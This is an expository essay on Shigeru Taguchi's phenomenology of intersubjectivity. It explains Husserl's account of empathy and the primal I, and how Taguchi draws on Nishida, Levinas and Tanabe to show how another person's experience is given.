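# Shigeru Taguchi on how other minds are given in experience

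## Husserl's account of how we experience another person

Shigeru Taguchi is a philosopher at Hokkaido University in Japan who studies the self, consciousness and the relations between subjects. Taguchi received a doctorate from the University of Wuppertal in 2003. As of 2024, Taguchi also directed Hokkaido's Center for Human Nature, Artificial Intelligence, and Neuroscience, according to *Shigeru Taguchi*, an entry in the Japanese researcher database researchmap. Hokkaido University's *TAGUCHI Shigeru* lists Edmund Husserl's phenomenology and the Japanese philosophers Kitarō Nishida and Hajime Tanabe among Taguchi's research subjects, and mentions joint work with mathematicians, neuroscientists and robotics researchers. In 2006, Taguchi published a book in German on what Husserl called the "primal I".

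Much of this work addresses the question of how I can experience a perspective that is not mine if everything I experience is my own experience. (As usual in phenomenology, "I" means whoever carries out the description.) Husserl (1859–1938) gave the best-known answer, and most later accounts, including Taguchi's, start from it or oppose it.

### Phenomenology and the epoché

Phenomenology is the study of how things appear in experience. On the Hokkaido University page, Taguchi describes it as an analysis of structures that usually escape notice because they are so obvious. For example, when I look at a cup on a table, I see only one side of it, but I still see it as a cup. I take it to have a back and an inside, and I would be startled to find that it had neither. Phenomenologists call the way something appears to someone its givenness, and appearing from one side is part of the givenness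 of a cup.

Husserl wanted to describe givenness without bringing in theories about its causes, so he suspended the everyday belief that the world exists whether or not anyone experiences it. He called this suspension the epoché. The phenomenologist does not doubt that a cup exists, but considers it only as it appears and asks what in experience makes it count as real. Hamauzu (2016), in *To live together with others*, traces the idea to 1905 and thinks it took shape alongside Husserl's first work on the experience of others.

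Other people are harder to account for than cups. If I restrict myself to what appears to me, I seem to cut myself off from other minds. Husserl opens the fifth of his *Cartesian Meditations* with the charge that phenomenology therefore ends in solipsism, the view that only I exist. The book grew out of lectures he gave in Paris and Strasbourg in 1929 and came out in French in 1931; the fifth meditation takes up about half of it. Husserl responds by describing how other people appear before he argues about solipsism. I experience them as things in the world, with a place and a weight, and at the same time as subjects who see that same world and see me in it.

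This description matters for objectivity as well as for our knowledge of other people. In Husserl's analysis, an objective thing is there for everyone. If "everyone" had no sense for me, "objective" wouldn't either, and the cup would be only a stable pattern in my own experience.

### The restriction to what is my own

Husserl begins with a second epoché, narrower than the general one, in which I leave out of account everything whose sense refers to another subject. Imagining myself alone would not be enough, because even the sole survivor of a plague, Husserl remarks, still lives in a world that anyone could experience. With a teacup, for example, I must set aside that someone made it, that it is customarily used for drinking tea, and that anyone who walked into the room could see it. I still experience it as having a front and a back. My own toothache also remains, but if somebody across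 the table has one, I am left at this stage with only a body holding a hand against its cheek.

My own body stands out in what is left because it is the only object in which I feel sensations and which I move directly. I can also touch one of my hands with the other, and the same hand can alternate between feeling and being felt. Husserl calls such a body a *Leib*, or living body, which the English translation renders as "animate organism".

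Sakakibara (榊原), in *フッサールにおける他者経験の構造と発生*, a study of the structure and genesis of the experience of others, explains that Husserl starts from finished, ordinary experience, removes an upper layer, and checks whether the layer beneath can stand without it. Nobody need ever have lived in the lower layer by itself, and Husserl rules out reading the account as a story about infancy in which a solitary consciousness later discovers other people. Sakakibara also finds a gap in the account. Husserl does not show that the sense "my living body" could have arisen without other people; he finds it already there and builds on it. This is a weakness, since the whole next step depends on that sense.

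### Pairing

Husserl holds that when a second body resembling mine comes into view, the two immediately form a pair. Pairing is a kind of association in which two things stand out together and each takes on something of the other's sense. It happens without any decision on my part, and it occurs throughout experience, not only with people. Husserl illustrates this transfer of sense with a child who once grasps what scissors are for and from then on sees scissors as scissors at first glance, without recalling the earlier scissors or comparing the two.

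When I experience another person, the sense I transfer to them is "living body". This differs from the scissors case in two ways. The original from which I draw the sense is my own body, so it is always present. And I can never confirm the transferred sense in the way the child can confirm the sense of the new scissors, by picking them up and cutting.

It is hard to say how the other's body resembles mine, because I know my own largely from within and the other's from the outside. Husserl answers that my body is also a thing that moves about in space. Mine is always "here" and the other's is "there", but I could walk over and make that "there" my "here". The other's body therefore calls up the way mine would look if I were standing in its place. Ishida, in *フッサール現象学における感情移入の問題*, a study of the problem of empathy in Husserl, objects that I have to invent this view of myself from over there,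 so I cannot simply read the resemblance off from the two bodies. Ishida suspects that my body responds to the other body before I notice any likeness, as when people on a crowded pavement avoid one another at a glance. This seems a fair correction, which keeps pairing as a description but changes the account of what triggers it.

### The cup and the toothache

Pairing makes possible what Husserl calls appresentation, which is awareness of something as there along with what I perceive, although I do not perceive it itself. In the simplest case, I see the front of a cup and am also aware of its back as there.

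Suppose the person across the table has a toothache. I see the hand on the cheek and the careful chewing, and I am aware of the pain as there, in that person, though I do not feel it. In this respect the pain is like the back of the cup. I can turn the cup round so that the back becomes the front, but I can do nothing similar with the toothache. Husserl says that such a fulfilment is excluded *a priori* for another person's pain, that is, whatever the circumstances.

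He compares another's experience with my own past, which I also cannot bring back into the present. The toothache I had last winter is over, and I can now only remember it. But as Suzuki (鈴木) points out in *他者経験の表現とその倫理的当為*, a study of Husserl's theory of communication, the person who remembers an experience is the one who had it, whereas I have never had and never will have the experience I find in someone else.

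Husserl argues that another person's experiences are not directly accessible to me because inaccessibility is part of what "another" means, not because I lack a good enough instrument. If what belongs to the other were directly accessible to me, it would be a part of my own life, and "he himself and I myself would be the same". Suppose a surgeon wired another person's nerve to my brain, so that my jaw throbbed whenever theirs did. The toothache I felt would be mine, despite its unusual cause, and the other person would still have their own. Any other attempt to gain direct access would likewise only add to my own experiences.

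The other's pain still has its own kind of confirmation, so I cannot believe whatever I like about it. The person flinches at cold water, chews on the left, and looks relieved on coming back from the dentist. Each of these leads me to expect more behaviour of the same sort, and those expectations are either met or not. In Husserl's terms, I continue to experience the other's body as a living body as long as its behaviour, though constantly changing, stays harmonious. If the behaviour becomes discordant, I come to experience the body as a "pseudo-organism". The confirming evidence consists of further behaviour with further appresented feeling, and never includes the pain itself, so confirmation depends on coherence over time. On this account, something is "other" if I can keep verifying it without ever having it in the original.

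The person opposite me sees the side of the cup that I cannot see. Husserl argues that once I experience others, every object acquires a further layer, the ways in which it could appear to them. I see the front and they see the back of the same cup, which is now an object in the full sense because it is there for anyone.

### Neither inference nor imitation

Husserl called our experience of other people empathy (*Einfühlung*), a word that in his usage has nothing to do with compassion. When he took up the subject, there were two rival explanations of this experience.

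John Stuart Mill held that we know other minds by analogy. I am in pain when I groan, and that body groans as I do, so it is probably in pain. Husserl denies that we reason this way, for the same reason that the child does not infer that the thing on the table is a pair of scissors. The inference is also a bad one, according to an objection that Husserl and the psychologist Theodor Lipps reached separately and that Jardine (2017) sets out in *Empathy, Embodiment, and the Person*. The resemblance shows at most that some events look like my expressions of pain but do not express any pain of mine. To conclude that someone else is in pain, I must already have the idea of someone else. Husserl's student Edith Stein allowed that we sometimes reason by analogy when a particular gesture puzzles us, but by then we have already recognized the person as a person.

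Lipps replaced the inference with an instinct. On his theory, when I see an angry gesture, I feel an urge to imitate it. Because I have made such gestures when angry, the urge revives my earlier anger, which I then think into the gesture. If nothing interrupts the process, I end up feeling angry along with the other person. Husserl took the word *Einfühlung* from Lipps but rejected the mechanism, calling the appeal to instinct a refuge of phenomenological ignorance. Stein's criticism, as Jardine reports it, is more damaging. If I wince at your wince and a memory of toothache stirs in me, I have reached only a toothache of my own. This may explain how moods spread through a crowd, but it does not explain how I know that the pain is yours. According to Ishida, Husserl also complained in his manuscripts that Lipps was so absorbed in the expression of feelings that he overlooked the fact that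 I must see a living body before I can see it express anything.

### The objection that the other is a copy of me

Critics have made much the same complaint about Husserl. He begins by removing from my experience everything that comes from others, so what remains is mine by definition. He then builds the other out of what remains, by transferring the sense of my body to a body that looks like mine and filling it with what I would experience if I were there. He seems to concede the point when he calls the other a "modification" of myself and an analogue of what is my own, and says that the other is constituted "in me". On this reading, the toothache I find in the person across the table is my own toothache placed in another jaw. I have met a variation on myself, and I cannot experience anything about the other person that has no counterpart in me.

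Sato (2022), in *Survey of Previous Studies on Husserl's Theory of the Other (2)*, sorts criticisms of Husserl's theory into three groups: that he never arrives at an other who is my equal, that he never arrives at an actual other, and that he leaves the analysis unfinished. Klaus Held's criticism belongs to the second group. In Ishida's account, Held argues that the imagination Husserl relies on can supply only a fictional me. Ishida thinks this objection survives Antonio Aguirre's defence of Husserl. Rosen (2021), in *The Givenness of Other People*, argues that Husserl's theory cannot account for the uniqueness and otherness that people have in our experience. Emmanuel Levinas went further and rejected the attempt to treat the other as something that my consciousness intends.

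Husserl's best reply is that I take the other for someone who sees the room from "there", not for a duplicate with my view from "here". My whole experience has the content that goes with being here, while the experience I find in the other has the content that goes with being there. No single subject can have both at the same moment, so if the second experience is going on now, it is going on in somebody else. The phrase "in me" is also less damaging to his account than it sounds. It means that the sense "another person" must be confirmed in my experience if it is to mean anything to me. The same is true of the sense "cup", and it doesn't follow that I create cups.

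Husserl anticipated a further form of the worry and asked whether an abyss separates my sphere from the other's. He replied that I actually see someone else, and do not first see a mere body and then treat it as a signal of a hidden mind. In his words, "What I actually see is not a sign and not a mere analogue." Suzuki considers this self-defeating because if I perceive the other's mind along with the body, it is no longer inaccessible, and Husserl has crossed the abyss only by removing the inaccessible mind beyond it. That verdict seems too quick, since Husserl says in the same passage that all perception takes in more than it strictly presents, as when I perceive a house and see only its front. Likewise, I can perceive someone in pain without having the pain.

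Held's objection is harder to answer. The argument from "here" and "there" shows that the experience I ascribe to the body opposite cannot be mine, but not that the ascription captures anything beyond what I have put into it. Harmonious behaviour provides a check, because people regularly fail to do what I would do in their place and I revise my view of them. Husserl also notes that understanding others brings out new features in myself. Still, the Meditation establishes only a subject at another point of view whose experience I cannot have. It explains much less about the other as this particular person, or as someone who addresses me and wants an answer.

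### Beyond the Meditation

Husserl knew that the text was incomplete. He mentions social acts, which one person directs at another, but leaves their study for later. He also kept revising the book for a German edition that he never finished. Hamauzu, in *The Reception of Husserl's Phenomenology in Japanese Philosophy*, calls the fifth meditation the tip of the iceberg. Husserl's manuscripts on intersubjectivity, the relation among subjects through which they share one world, run from 1905 to 1935. They fill three volumes of his collected works, which were not published until 1973. Hamauzu observes that many of the philosophers who made their names by criticising Husserl's theory had never seen these manuscripts.

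Some of these pages bear directly on the objection. In a 1930 manuscript that Suzuki examines, Husserl separates two layers of another's mental life. One shows in the living body, as an ache is present in a wince. The other, which includes judgements, does not. I learn that the sufferer blames a careless dentist only by being told, and Husserl thinks that looking further at the speaker could not rule out that the words are misleading. A year later he returned to the image of an abyss, writing that even this word was too weak for the depth that divides the flow of my life from my neighbour's. Elsewhere, in a passage that Ishida quotes, he describes the other as a "co-subject" who faces the world beside me and is more than an object within it.

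All of these attempts begin with me and then look for the other. Taguchi questions that starting point using the primal I, Husserl's late term for the I that is always already experiencing. In *Neither one nor many*, Taguchi understands the primal I as neither one ego among several nor a single ego that contains them all.

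## Taguchi's reading of the primal I: why self and other cannot be counted together

In *Consciousness Without Boundaries?*, a 2019 chapter that reworks a Japanese article of 2017, Taguchi argues that we cannot find any border between my experiences and everyone else's. Husserl suggests such a border in the *Cartesian Meditations* when he starts from what is my own and asks how another person can appear within it.

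### The capsule picture

People often imagine consciousness as a capsule containing my perceptions, memories and moods. Physical things are outside it, and other people are further capsules whose contents I cannot see. Taguchi connects this picture with a separation between the mind's representations and their objects, which the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and Charles Taylor have also criticised. Husserl rejected the capsule picture too. According to the philosopher Dan Zahavi (2010), in *Husserl and the ‘absolute’*, he thought it nonsensical to ask how we get outside the sphere of consciousness, because the question arises only for someone who already thinks of the mind as cut off from the world.

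Suppose I look for the wall of the capsule. I am conscious of both the nearby cup and the distant church tower, so the wall does not run between them. What I see grows vaguer towards the edges, but I never see a line with something else on the other side. If I did, I would be conscious of the other side too, and the line would run through my experience instead of around it.

I never witness my consciousness stopping, even in sleep. I work out afterwards from the clock that it stopped, so sleep is only an apparent counterexample. In a later chapter, *How to Become Conscious of Consciousness* (2023), Taguchi argues that we can form a concept of consciousness only by contrasting it with its absence, as in sleep, fainting or anaesthesia, or with the consciousness of other people. So the *concept* has surroundings, even if I find none around my own experiencing.

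Taguchi's term for this lack of surroundings is "non-contextual". In *Non-contextual self*, Taguchi (2018) holds that individuals can appear only in some context, but that one kind of experience fits into no context. This cup is one cup because there could be another beside it on the table. In the same way, I am one person among the four in the room. But my experiencing of the room has nothing beside it, because anything I tried to put there would be one more thing I experience. This does not make consciousness infinitely large, since large things also need surroundings.

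If consciousness is not a closed capsule, we can no longer explain the difference between self and other by saying that the other begins where I stop. My consciousness has no outer boundary, yet I still don't feel another person's toothache. Taguchi therefore asks how there can be any otherness if no boundaries divide one consciousness from another.

### From "pure consciousness" to the primal I

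On Taguchi's account, Husserl's first answer relied on the idea of "pure consciousness". In the epoché, I set aside my belief that I am a particular human being with a name and a body, and only experiencing as such remains. The early Husserl thought of this as "indefinite". If he left open whose experiencing it is, he did not need to define its boundaries.

Taguchi writes that this idea collapsed, and that the collapse led Husserl to the primal I. The weak point can be reconstructed with two toothaches, one that I feel and one that I find in the person opposite. I have the first directly and am aware of the second only by appresentation. But if the experiencing belongs to nobody in particular, there is no one to whom one ache is closer than the other, so the difference between self and other disappears along with the wall. Husserl therefore needed an "I" again, but it could not be the one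 inside the capsule.

Husserl describes the primal I in section 54 of *The Crisis of European Sciences and Transcendental Phenomenology*, his last major work, where he discusses a paradox. Human beings are a small part of the world, but the world has its sense as a world only through the experience of subjects like us. How can a part constitute the whole? ("Constitute" here means to give something its sense in experience, not to manufacture it.) Husserl first replies that the world is constituted by a community of subjects, a "we", and that these subjects are not human beings considered as objects in the world. He then corrects himself, saying that he moved to the "we" too fast and forgot the person doing the philosophy.

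When I perform the epoché, all of humanity becomes something that appears to me, together with "the whole distinction and ordering of the personal pronouns". So the "I" who performs it is not the "I" that contrasts with "you" and "they". Husserl says that we call it "I" only by equivocation, although we have no better word. This primal I "can never lose its uniqueness and personal indeclinability". To decline a word is to change its form, as from "cup" to "cups", and the primal I has no plural. But Husserl immediately adds that it makes *itself* declinable. It constitutes a community of other subjects and then counts itself as one member, privileged only in being me.

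Taguchi's *Das Problem des "Ur-Ich" bei Edmund Husserl* (2006) also approaches the primal I through the paradox. It examines what the subtitle calls the self-evident "nearness" of the self. One chapter title presents the primal I as a question that the paradox forces on us, and another describes the self as both "nearness" and "difference". In 2019 Taguchi still called the book the only monograph on the primal I. Pogonyailo (2017), in a fourteen-page Russian review, focuses on how Taguchi clarifies the primal I phenomenologically and on what this nearness is.

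Nearness need not exclude other people. Taguchi cites a manuscript in which Husserl describes an inward direction of phenomenology, where the way into all others goes through my own inside. This way first reaches them as inner others, rather than as people seen from outside in space and time, and only then leads to the world and to human existence, including my own. This makes no sense on the capsule picture, because going deeper into my capsule would take me further from yours, but if there is no wall, going inward does not take me away from anyone.

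### Neither one nor many

Husserl claims that the primal I has no plural. Taguchi concludes from this, in *Neither One Nor Many* (2019), that the primal I is neither one of many egos nor a single ego containing them.

I can count the four people in a room, including myself, because we are items of one kind in one setting. The primal I, the experiencing in which all four of us appear, is neither a fifth item nor the same thing as me, the fourth person. It is not simply "one" either, because "one" is also an answer to the question "how many?" A lone cup on a table is one cup because there could have been two. A second primal I makes no sense, so calling it "one" would exclude nothing. Taguchi notes that the German idealist Friedrich Schelling also said that the I is neither one nor many in the empirical sense. Schelling, however, went on to stress an absolute unity of the I.

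Taguchi adds that this character is nothing extraordinary, since natural languages show it too. English plurals give some idea of how. "Cups" means one cup and another cup, but "we" means me together with some others, not one I and another I. If I am at a table with two other people and each of us says "I", a listener can count three speakers. But when I say "I have a toothache", I don't first look over the three of us to find out who has it.

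The word "now" works similarly. *The monoid-now* (2023), which Taguchi co-wrote, gives a mathematical form to Husserl's "standing-streaming now". The content of the present changes constantly, yet it is always now. The paper describes this with a monoid, which in category theory (a branch of mathematics that describes things by means of arrows) is a structure with only one object, so every arrow starts from that object and returns to it. From a monoid one can construct a coslice category, in which each of those arrows becomes an object. The result has many objects and corresponds to the familiar view of time as a row of separate moments. Both descriptions are correct, and the row of moments is derived from the monoid. Husserl draws a similar comparison in the *Crisis*, where he says that the present I constitutes a past I when it remembers, and constitutes another I in an analogous way.

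Taguchi (2019), in *Extreme obviousness and the "zero-person" perspective*, explains why philosophers find something so obvious hard to see. Ordinary life automatically goes unnoticed, and phenomenologists need a deliberate method to bring it to light. I am usually busy with the cup, or with what you think of me, and in both cases I already treat myself as one person among others. The chapter's main claim is that phenomenology goes beyond studying experience from the first-person point of view. Phenomenologists think from a "zero-person" perspective, which lets us understand how one's own first-person experience relates to other people's and to the third-person perspective.

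Taguchi uses "zero-person" to mean a primitive perspective within our experience. The first person in grammar is first because there is a second and a third, while the zero stands for experiencing before I have sorted it into mine, yours and theirs. This differs from the view from nowhere, a description of the world with every trace of the observer removed. Zahavi points out that Husserl thought such a view was nonsense.

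### A single ego above all persons

Two simpler readings of the primal I have support in Husserl's text. One takes it to be a single ego above all individual persons. In the *Crisis*, Husserl speaks of an "always singular" I and an absolutely unique ego at the centre of all constitution, and he calls human beings the "self-objectification" of transcendental subjectivity (subjectivity as that to which the world appears). This reading also offers a solution to the capsule puzzle. If it is right, I find no border between your consciousness and mine because there is only one consciousness, in both of us, and I can understand your toothache because the subject who has it also has mine.

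In the encyclopedia entry *Ur-Ich in Husserl* (2023), Taguchi calls it a plain misunderstanding to see the primal I as a metaphysical ego beyond the empirical ones. The argument of *Neither One Nor Many* supports this, since a single all-encompassing ego would still be an entity with a number, namely one. Such an ego would also fail to explain how I encounter other people, because if the same subject lived in me and in the other person, I would not have met anyone else.

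Zahavi's work on Husserl's use of the word "absolute" supports Taguchi here, although it does not discuss the primal I. The Husserl scholars Dermot Moran and A. D. Smith read Husserl as saying that the world depends metaphysically on consciousness. Zahavi replies by citing a lecture course from 1922–23, in which Husserl calls the subject absolute because it appears to itself, whereas an object can appear only to something else. Husserl is describing how subjects show themselves, not positing a higher being in which they all take part.

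### A solitary ego that produces the others

The other reading, which has stronger evidence, makes the primal I a solitary ego that creates other people out of itself. Husserl says that the epoché puts me in "a unique sort of philosophical solitude" and that the world as it appears there is exclusively mine. He also says that the primal I constitutes the community of subjects "starting from itself and in itself". It seems that I exist first, then make the others by modifying myself, and finally take my place among them. A critic who thought that the fifth *Meditation* turned the other into a copy of me will find the same procedure here.

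Taguchi rejects this reading in the same encyclopedia entry, which describes the primal I as a fundamental phenomenon of being I, without which I could not experience being *with* others at all. In *Neither One Nor Many*, Taguchi adds that Husserl's talk of solitude seems misleading, and cites Antonio Aguirre's remark that the expression *solus ipse* ("myself alone") loses its meaning when applied to the unique I. Only someone who could have had company can be alone. Husserl partly recognises this when he says that the philosopher's solitude is unlike that of a castaway, who still knows that he belongs to society.

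This disposes of solipsism as a thesis about how many minds exist, because the primal I is not among the things being counted. It is a weaker reply to the charge that the primal I produces others. A distinction that Zahavi takes from the philosopher Rudolf Boehm helps here. Boehm holds that for Husserl nothing could exist without absolute consciousness, but that absolute consciousness is not enough to make anything else exist. It is therefore a necessary condition for other things without being what produces them. The same reply applied to Husserl's phrase "in me" in the fifth *Meditation*.

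Still, Husserl writes that another person gains validity for me through an "intentional modification" of myself, so Taguchi has to treat part of Husserl's vocabulary as a slip. That seems reasonable, since Husserl often complained about the words available to him, but it means Taguchi is to some extent correcting Husserl as well as interpreting him.

### Taguchi and Zahavi

Zahavi is among the few scholars who have written about the primal I in detail, and agrees with Taguchi that it does not commit Husserl to solipsism. In *Vindicating Husserl's primal I*, Zahavi (2015) asks whether self or other comes first. Zahavi answers that Husserl takes the two to be essentially related while also developing a notion of a primal ego, which Zahavi defends. In *Pure and poor*, Zahavi (2014) compares Husserl with the phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty on whether the difference between self and other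 is fundamental or develops from an earlier state in which the two are not yet distinct. Zahavi takes the primal I as a sign of how minimal the experiential self is, and concludes that we also need richer notions of the self, some of them socially constructed.

Taguchi's primal I cannot be counted, whereas a minimal self seems to be something that each conscious being has, and so something one could count. Taguchi's open disagreement with Zahavi, however, is about time. Zahavi criticised Taguchi's 2006 book for ignoring the link between the primal I and "primal consciousness", our awareness of our experiences as we live through them, before any reflection. Taguchi answers that the link exists but that the two problems differ. Husserl analyses primal consciousness without regard to other people, whereas the primal I, at least in Husserl's published works, belongs to the problem of intersubjectivity.

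The *Crisis* supports Taguchi's reading, since Husserl introduces the primal I there to correct a premature "we". But according to the later encyclopedia entry, the primal I comes to light in two main contexts, one of which is Husserl's theory of time, and this partly supports Zahavi's criticism.

A different criticism of Zahavi would, if it is right, also apply to Taguchi. *Zahavi’s Interpretation of Edmund Husserl’s Theory of Intersubjectivity and Its Limits* argues that Zahavi keeps the ego at the centre, whereas Husserl's late manuscripts describe a deeper streaming that belongs to no ego and underlies both me and others. On this view, an account that stops at any kind of "I" has not escaped solipsism. Taguchi moves partly towards this position, since *Non-contextual self* describes the primal I as a "non-individual self". Adopting it fully would bring back the problem with pure consciousness,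 because a stream that belongs to no one cannot be closer to me than to you.

### Does this explain the asymmetry, or only rename it?

On the capsule picture, the asymmetry between my toothache and yours is like the one between two closed rooms, with me in one and you in the other. An observer who could see into both would see two rooms of the same kind, so the asymmetry would only be a difference in where each of us is.

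Taguchi goes further. On his reading, I can picture two similar minds side by side only after I have made myself one person among others. The asymmetry between self and other does not come from a barrier between minds, so better access, even through the surgeon's wired nerve, could never remove it.

But you say "I" as well, and you can say everything about your experiencing that I have said about mine. Either each of us has a primal I, in which case we can count them after all, or only I have one, which is solipsism again. Husserl invites this objection when he says that every human being who carried out the epoché could recognise their own ultimate "I".

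Taguchi's distinction between levels allows the reply that I say "each of us" after I have taken my place in the community of subjects. At that level it is true, since there are as many subjects as people and I am one of them. The comparison with "now" shows how this can hold even though self and other cannot be counted together at the level of the primal I. Every moment of last week was "now" when it happened, and I can count those moments, but counting them does not make the present another moment of last week.

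This answers the charge of inconsistency, but the comparison with time fails for the same reason as Husserl's comparison of the other with my own past. Every moment in my past was once my present, but another person's experience never was. The comparison can explain how one I has many moments, but not how there comes to be someone who is not me.

Another approach would build other people into the self from the start. Cohen (2024), in *Subjectivity as a Plurality*, argues that the *Cartesian Meditations* rest more on a logic of parts and wholes than on a description of empathy, and that this logic shows the transcendental ego to be intrinsically intersubjective. If I am by nature part of a plurality, there is no need to explain how I get from myself to you. But a whole with parts looks very much like a context, and Taguchi says the primal I has none. The two views may be compatible if the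 parts depend on one another as a colour depends on a surface, since we do not count a colour and its surface as two things. Even then, you and I would belong to Cohen's whole in the same way, so the asymmetry between us would still need an explanation.

The concept of the primal I shows that the asymmetry between you and me is not a difference between two things of the same kind, and it explains why no instrument could remove it. But it does not explain what in my experience makes *you* someone else, since Husserl's own account of that step still relies on a modification of myself. Klaus Held's objection that this procedure yields only a fictional version of me therefore still applies. Taguchi turns to Nishida's essay "I and Thou" for an encounter that does not begin with me in this way.

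## How the other resists becoming an object: Nishida, Levinas and Tanabe

Kitarō Nishida (1870–1945), the founder of the Kyoto School of philosophy, published "I and Thou" in 1932. Discussing the essay, Taguchi quotes the Nishida scholar Masakatsu Fujita on how a person differs from a thing. I can give a thing a place and a meaning within my own perspective, so that it is in a sense "placed in me", but a "you" rejects the meaning I give.

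If I start keeping pens in a cup, it becomes a pen holder, and the cup can't object. But if I attribute the silence of the person across the table to a toothache, they may answer that the tooth is fine and that they are angry with me. Things can surprise me too, as when a china cup turns out to be plastic, but then I only replace one meaning of mine with another. The person has their own account of the silence, and I appear in it, perhaps as someone who never listens. This resistance can't stop me from ignoring their account or treating them as a tool or an obstacle, but it means that mine is never the only account of them, even when it is correct.

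Husserl also says that others see me in the world we share, but for him the sense "another subject" still starts from my own body. Nishida tries to avoid this starting point.

### From pure experience to "I and Thou"

Nishida's first book, *An Inquiry into the Good* (1911), begins from "pure experience", in which there is not yet a subject or an object. Someone absorbed in music does not notice a listener separate from the melody. In *西田とハイデガーにおける「私」と「汝」*, a comparison of Nishida with Martin Heidegger, Sakakibara explains that for Nishida meaning and judgement arise only when this unity breaks and present consciousness connects with past consciousness, for instance when I recognise the tune from last winter. Nishida took the facts of pure experience to be the only reality. He also thought that a single unifying power is at work in my thinking and in the universe.

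This removes the wall of the capsule, since experience no longer begins inside anybody, but it seems to remove other people as well. Taguchi treats pure experience as Nishida's first attempt at the problem of otherness, an attempt that "I and Thou" later overcomes, just as Husserl's primal I replaced his "pure consciousness". The difficulty looks much the same in both cases. If one power unifies your experience and mine, nothing explains why I feel only my own toothache when we both have one.

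In 1927 Nishida arrived at the idea of "place" (*basho*). Philosophers had long asked how a subject reaches its object, and Nishida answered that the two can be related only within a place that contains both. That place cannot be another object, so he called it nothingness and compared it to a mirror, which reflects things as they are by adding nothing of its own. Taguchi notes that this idea retains the unbounded character of pure experience.

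In "I and Thou", Nishida turns to the relation between two people. He grants that, as bodies, you and I are the same matter, but holds that as I and you we are absolutely other, and no universal includes us both. Yet each of us is a self only by recognising the other. He even writes that you are at the bottom of me and I am at the bottom of you.

Nishida argues for this last claim from self-awareness. When I am aware of myself, I both see and am seen, and Nishida holds that I find there something absolutely other that is nevertheless me. He then takes the large step of saying that this other must be a person and not a thing, so self-awareness is social from the start. Sakakibara points out that Nishida also connects the absolute other with death, and considers whether it could mean my own death, in which I absolutely cease to be myself. If so, some of what Nishida writes about the absolute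 other is not about other people.

Nishida applies the same idea to memory. He writes that I am one person over time because today's I sees yesterday's I as a "you", and yesterday's I sees today's in the same way. Husserl had used my past to explain the other, and Nishida avoids the difficulty in that comparison by reversing the order of explanation. But this commits him to the strong claim that even remembering last winter's toothache is already like meeting somebody.

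On Sakakibara's reading, neither I nor you comes first. In *Being and Time*, Heidegger seems to hold the opposite view, that only someone who has faced their own death and resolved on their own existence can be with others authentically.

In the essay, Nishida says that I know you through your call and your response to me, and that without that response I could not know myself either. He denies that I know you by entering into your feelings, and says I know you better by quarrelling with you than by sympathising. For example, I learn more when someone tells me that the silence was anger than I would have learned by sympathising over the toothache.

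### Levinas on meaning without a context

Levinas describes a similar resistance, but without Nishida's reciprocity. Most things get their meaning from their context. A white coat means one thing in a dentist's surgery and another in a bakery. In *Totality and Infinity* (1961), Levinas describes the other as "the possibility of a signification without a context", a phrase that Taguchi quotes. I can place the person in the white coat by job, age and accent, but none of this explains what it is to have that person look up and speak to me.

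Another passage of the book, which Kojima (2013) quotes in French in *What Matters after Stripping Masks*, comes very close to Taguchi's claim that self and other cannot be counted together. Levinas writes there that the other person and I do not add up to a number, that the group in which I say "you" or "we" is not a plural of "I", and that we do not fall under a common concept. Taguchi reaches this view from my side of the relation, through the primal I, while Levinas starts from the side of the other.

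Levinas and Nishida disagree about whether the relation between self and other is symmetrical. Nishida's formula has two matching halves, one about me and one about you. Levinas thinks the relation is asymmetrical. I can speak of what I owe you, but I could compare it with what you owe me only from a standpoint outside us both. Nishida's claim that "you are you by recognising me" seems to need such a standpoint. He could reply that I learn this from your answer, but then only you are in a position to assert it. Levinas seems to have the better argument here.

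In *ケアの倫理をもとめて（その三）*, Aoyagi (2023) compares Nishida and Levinas as philosophers of care and looks for a way to keep both views. Nishida finds care in what passes between you and me as we deal with things together, while Levinas finds it in a sensitivity by which I carry your suffering. Aoyagi argues that the care Levinas describes underlies the care Nishida describes, and that people move back and forth between the two.

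In *Otherwise than Being* (1974), Levinas finds the other within the self. "The self, a hostage, is already substituted for the others," he writes. Substitution here means that I am answerable for you before I have agreed to anything, not that I imagine myself in your place. Heidegger had argued that nobody can take another's death away from them, even by dying in their place, and that my death is therefore what is most my own. Levinas finds my uniqueness in the fact that nobody can take over my responsibility. If you have a toothache and ask me for help, I cannot take over your pain, but I am still the one you asked, even if I send somebody else.

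When discussing Nishida, Taguchi cites this passage, including Levinas's remark that "I am an other" is not meant as alienation. Taguchi adds that people constantly ignore how strange this is in everyday life, but that it can become an explicit problem that dominates the consciousness of a person with schizophrenia.

*Substitution as a Definition of "I"*, an essay Taguchi published in Japanese in 2012, has a subtitle that pairs the uniqueness of the subject with a "relentless universality". On such a definition, "I" means whoever cannot pass their responsibility to someone else, so I am not first an individual who later takes on duties. It is less obvious how this can be universal. If I tell myself that anybody in my position would have to help, I become one case among many and can look for someone else to do it. Taguchi points out that Levinas rejects this kind of generalisation, along with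 the viewpoint of a third party. The universality would then have to come from my being responsible to everyone, rather than from a rule that applies to everyone.

Substitution makes it hard to think of the self as complete before it meets anyone. But it describes what I owe to someone who suffers and explains little about how that person's suffering appears to me, so Taguchi turns to Tanabe for that.

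### Mediation

Hajime Tanabe (1885–1962) studied with Husserl and became Nishida's sharpest critic. His central concept is mediation, which he describes as connecting by cutting. Taguchi (2019), in *Mediation-based phenomenology*, defines it as "a non-separable occurrence of differentiating and connecting". This differs from mediation in the ordinary sense, where a third party comes between two others who were already there, as an interpreter does between a patient and a dentist.

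The front of a cup, for example, hides the back from me and, in the same event, makes me aware that there is a back.

Taguchi argues that the "things themselves", which phenomenologists set out to describe, are occurrences of this kind, neither material objects nor merely subjective experiences. In an article on sameness, Taguchi makes the related claim that in perception we experience a thing as the same only through differences. Part of the evidence is that our eyes make tiny movements even when we fix them on a point, and an image held perfectly still on the retina fades. Taguchi's purpose is partly to answer critics who call phenomenology a philosophy of the subject. In *Phenomenological and Mediational Redefinition of the Concept of "Reality"*, the final report of a four-year project, Taguchi (2022) uses Tanabe's concept to show that phenomenology also covers physical phenomena.

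The 2019 article takes intersubjectivity as one of its test cases. Applied to the toothache, the definition starts with the wince across the table, rather than with my mind or yours. In the wince I am aware of a pain that I do not have. My not having it separates us, but it is also part of what I am aware of, since a pain that I had would be mine. Even with the surgeon's wired nerve, my link to your pain would still be the wince. The inaccessibility of your pain is therefore the way in which it is there for me as yours, not a gap that the wince has to bridge. "Mine" and "yours" arise together from this event, because until something like it happens, I have nobody else's toothache to contrast with my own and so no reason to call my own "mine".

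Only the last step departs from Husserl. It bears on the complaint that he makes the other a copy of me, because if mediation comes first, there is no self that is already complete and could be copied.

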